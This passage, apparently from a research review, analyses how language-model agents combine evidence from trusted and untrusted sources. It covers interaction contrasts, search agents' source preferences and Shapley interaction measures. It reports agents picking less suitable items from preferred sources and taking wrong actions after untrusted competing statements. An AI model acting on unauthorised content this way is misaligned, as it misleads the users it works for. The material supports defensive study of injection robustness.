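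The difference of gaps also depends on the use of log-odds. Suppose the target is a single token, and apply the average changes in score to three starting probabilities. On the probability scale, the results are:

| Probability before the statement | Support gap | Competition gap | Difference of gaps | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .99 | .004 | .045 | +.041 | .049 |
| .50 | .123 | .139 | +.016 | .262 |
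| .10 | .053 | .022 | −.031 | .075 |

The difference of gaps changes sign, but the contrast stays positive because the trusted label raises the probability in one case and lowers it in the other, and no increasing transformation can reverse either effect.

The same distinction matters in other fields. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, found 188 significant interactions between genetic scores and sex, and 46% of them disappeared on some rescaling of the trait. They point out that rescaling can't remove an interaction in which a gene's effect changes sign. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed experiments in which people judged repeated statements true more often than new ones. Repetition usually raised the probability of a "true" response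 most for ambiguous statements, but its effect could be constant on a probit scale, which resembles log-odds.

### From scores to actions

Liao and colleagues also had the models produce complete actions, and added a fifth model, the 2024 DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Changing the source label changed the audited part of the action in 1.7% of supporting cases and 5.4% of competing cases. The difference was 3.8 percentage points before rounding, with an interval from 3.2 to 4.4. Across models, it ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen3-4B to 8.7 for DeepSeek.

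These percentages count changes in any direction. To get an interaction contrast, we need the error rates in the four conditions:

| Statement | Errors, trusted | Errors, untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| supports the target | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| competes with the target | 12.2% | 9.5% |

The contrast in accuracy is 94.3 − 94.0 − 87.8 + 90.5 = 3.0 points. It is 7.9 points for Llama, 4.7 for DeepSeek and less than 2 for each of the others. A clear interaction in the scores can therefore have little effect on actions. Without an added statement, the models were right 93.3% of the time, so most targets could lose some log-odds and remain the model's choice. A supporting statement also can't improve an action that is already correct, which limits how much accuracy can rise in the first row of the table.

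An "error" here is a departure from the original target. This standard is doubtful for trusted competing statements, because the policy allows trusted records to decide the action. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a related experiment that trusted evidence can supersede the original answer. The untrusted label turned a wrong action into a correct one in 4.0% of competing cases, but in some of these cases the model was therefore using the source label as intended. In another 1.2%, the untrusted label turned a correct action into a wrong one, which is harder to justify.

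Another comparison measured error rates with and without the policy. Without it, the error rate was 14.9% with untrusted competing statements and 15.9% with trusted ones. With it, the rates fell to 9.5% and 12.2%. These are drops of 5.4 and 3.7 points, so only 1.7 points of the policy's benefit depended on the source. If the policy had only made models ignore untrusted sources, the rate with trusted statements would not have fallen. Much of its effect was to make the models keep to the original target, whatever the source of the competing statement.

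### Source and content in search results

Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the same two cues in agents that choose among search results. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, they tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on searches for products, hotels and academic papers. They first estimated which websites each model preferred, using items that met the same requirements. They then compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two.

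Agents chose the less suitable item at a median rate of 68% when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from a dispreferred one. The median rate was 2% with the sources reversed and 19% when both sources were neutral. Compared with the neutral rate, the first arrangement raised the rate by 49 percentage points and the reversed one lowered it by 17, which looks like an interaction between source and suitability.

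In log-odds, however, the three rates are about +0.75, −3.89 and −1.45. If the effects of source and suitability were additive, the neutral value would lie halfway between the other two, at −1.57, or a rate of 17%, which is close to the observed 19%. The calculation is rough because the rates are medians over different models and domains. Song and colleagues also used the same runs to classify the sources and to calculate the rates, which probably exaggerates the gap between 68% and 2%.

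In a separate experiment, they swapped the source information of two equally suitable items and kept the rest of the text fixed. In all 36 combinations of model and domain, agents selected an item more often, by 2.5 to 64.7 points, when it displayed the preferred source. Like the label-only control of Liao and colleagues, this swap isolates the effect of the source. It doesn't measure an interaction, because the suitability of the items doesn't vary.

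*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an interaction that no change of scale could remove. Models chose between research papers with equivalent content and different publication venues. They chose the paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. A venue with no influence would be chosen about half the time, so the journal's name helped health papers and hurt computer vision papers. This is sensible because the journal publishes medical research, so a large interaction between source and content is not in itself evidence of a fault.

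### Three backgrounds for the same eight pieces

The two-by-two design adds one statement to a nearly complete prompt. Liao and colleagues scored each target under all 2⁸ = 256 subsets of its eight pieces of context to see how evidence combines when other evidence is missing. They labelled a piece "invalid" if its source was unauthorised and it favoured a different answer. The approach follows *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which classified the interactions behind language models' legal judgments as reliable or unreliable.

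For each background, they calculated the effects of all 92 sets of one to three pieces and kept the 50 strongest, ignoring sign. They then divided each set's strength equally among its members and added up the invalid pieces' shares. A pair with one invalid member contributed half its strength to this total. To correct for the share expected by chance, they subtracted the average share obtained with randomly shuffled labels.

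| Background | Question it answers | Excess share of invalid pieces |
|---|---|---|
| empty | What do these pieces do together when the prompt contains no other evidence? | +.027 |
| averaged | What do they do together on average, over partial prompts of every size? | +.027 |
| full | What changes when they are removed from the complete prompt? | −.004 |

The averaged version is the Shapley interaction index, which suits an experimenter who doesn't know which evidence will be missing. The full background matches the prompt that the agent actually receives, and in that background the invalid pieces had no more than their expected share.

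Unauthorised evidence can affect the target's score in a complete prompt even when its share is near its chance level. The excess is a relative measure, so it can be zero while every piece affects the score. In the two-by-two experiment, an untrusted competing statement lowered the target's score by 1.098 with all the supporting evidence present.

In one of the paper's examples, an interaction depends on the background. A trusted record contains the correct order number, R-7020, while a neighbouring record and a note about a failed exchange both contain R-8120. With no other evidence in the prompt, the trusted record and the note have a contrast of −49.0. The dividend of all three pieces is +48.9, so adding the neighbouring record to the background changes the contrast to about −0.2.

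A likely explanation is that any one of the three pieces shows the model what an order number looks like. Whichever piece is added first makes most of the target's tokens far more probable, and the others add little. A function that outputs 1 when at least one of three features is present has the same pattern, with a dividend of −1 for each pair and +1 for all three. The published effects don't prove this explanation, but an interaction of this kind would reflect the nearly empty prompt more than trust in the wrong record.

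### Do the interaction scores predict changed actions?

To link the scores to behaviour, Liao and colleagues had the four main models produce actions from three versions of each prompt. The full version contained all eight pieces, the mixed version lacked one valid piece, and the clean version also lacked all the invalid ones. In one task, the user's request authorised two bags, while an outdated preference was for four. Qwen3-4B answered "two" with the full version, "four" with the mixed version, which lacked the request, and "two" with the clean version, which lacked both the request and the preference.

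These are three of the four combinations of valid and invalid evidence. The missing one keeps the request and removes the outdated preference. If the model would also answer "two" there, the contrast in correctness is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 1, because the outdated preference causes an error only when the request is absent.

The mixed and clean prompts produced different actions in 24.6% of 12,120 comparisons. The researchers used AUROC to test how well different measures predicted these changes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a changed action scores higher than a randomly chosen one with an unchanged action, so guessing gives .5.

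| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| share of Shapley interactions | .813 |
| plain difference in the target's score | .849 |
| both together, on tasks not used for fitting | .868 |

The Shapley measure predicts whether actions change. In the tenth of cases where it was highest, 71.7% of actions changed, compared with 3.8% in the lowest tenth. But a simple difference between two scores predicted the changes better, and it does not require the 256 prompts needed to compute the exact interactions. Adding the Shapley measure raised the AUROC by only .019 (interval .012 to .027). Liao and colleagues therefore recommend interactions for finding which pieces combine, not as the best predictor of actions.

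This agrees with *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which proves that single-feature attributions with certain standard properties, including Shapley-based ones, may do no better than guessing about a model's behaviour. It also proves that running the model repeatedly on the question of interest can work better. Here, however, the attributions did better than guessing, with an AUROC of .813.

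Predicting that an answer will change is also different from predicting that it will be wrong. Qwen3-4B was wrong in 27.4% of mixed prompts and 27.3% of clean ones, although its answers differed between the two in 24.4% of cases. Most of those changes must have been from one wrong answer to another, because removing the valid evidence often left too little information to choose correctly. Across the four models, 2.4% of comparisons (interval 2.1 to 3.0) followed the pattern in the baggage example, where the model was wrong only in the mixed version. The signed effect of the invalid evidence on the score predicted this pattern with an AUROC of .759.

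### When other pieces have the same role

Unlike most other pieces, an invalid piece comes from an unauthorised source and offers a different answer. To find out which difference produced the excess, Liao and colleagues compared invalid pieces with increasingly similar ones. For these tests, they used the empty background and counted the full strength of every set that contained at least one invalid piece.

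| Comparison | Excess for invalid pieces |
|---|---|
| labels shuffled among all pieces | +.061 |
| labels shuffled among pieces with the same type of content | +.040 |
| other pieces with concrete values or similar operational content | +.009 |
| other pieces with the same competing role, where available | −.018 |

The excess shrank as the comparison became stricter, and it became negative with role-matched pieces, both for choices of tool (−.028) and for argument values (−.013). Pieces that offer an answer to the same question take part in strong interactions whether or not their source is authorised. The positive excess is therefore evidence about competing content and can't be attributed to the source.

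The scores for individual targets also depend on the scale. When the researchers used log-probabilities instead of log-odds, the average excess remained positive, but only 36.5% of the targets in the top fifth stayed there. The labels add further uncertainty. Three outside annotators relabelled 300 targets, and their consensus matched the original labels for 78.9% of the pieces. With the consensus labels, the fractional excess in that sample was +.020 for the empty background, +.012 for the average and −.013 for the full prompt.
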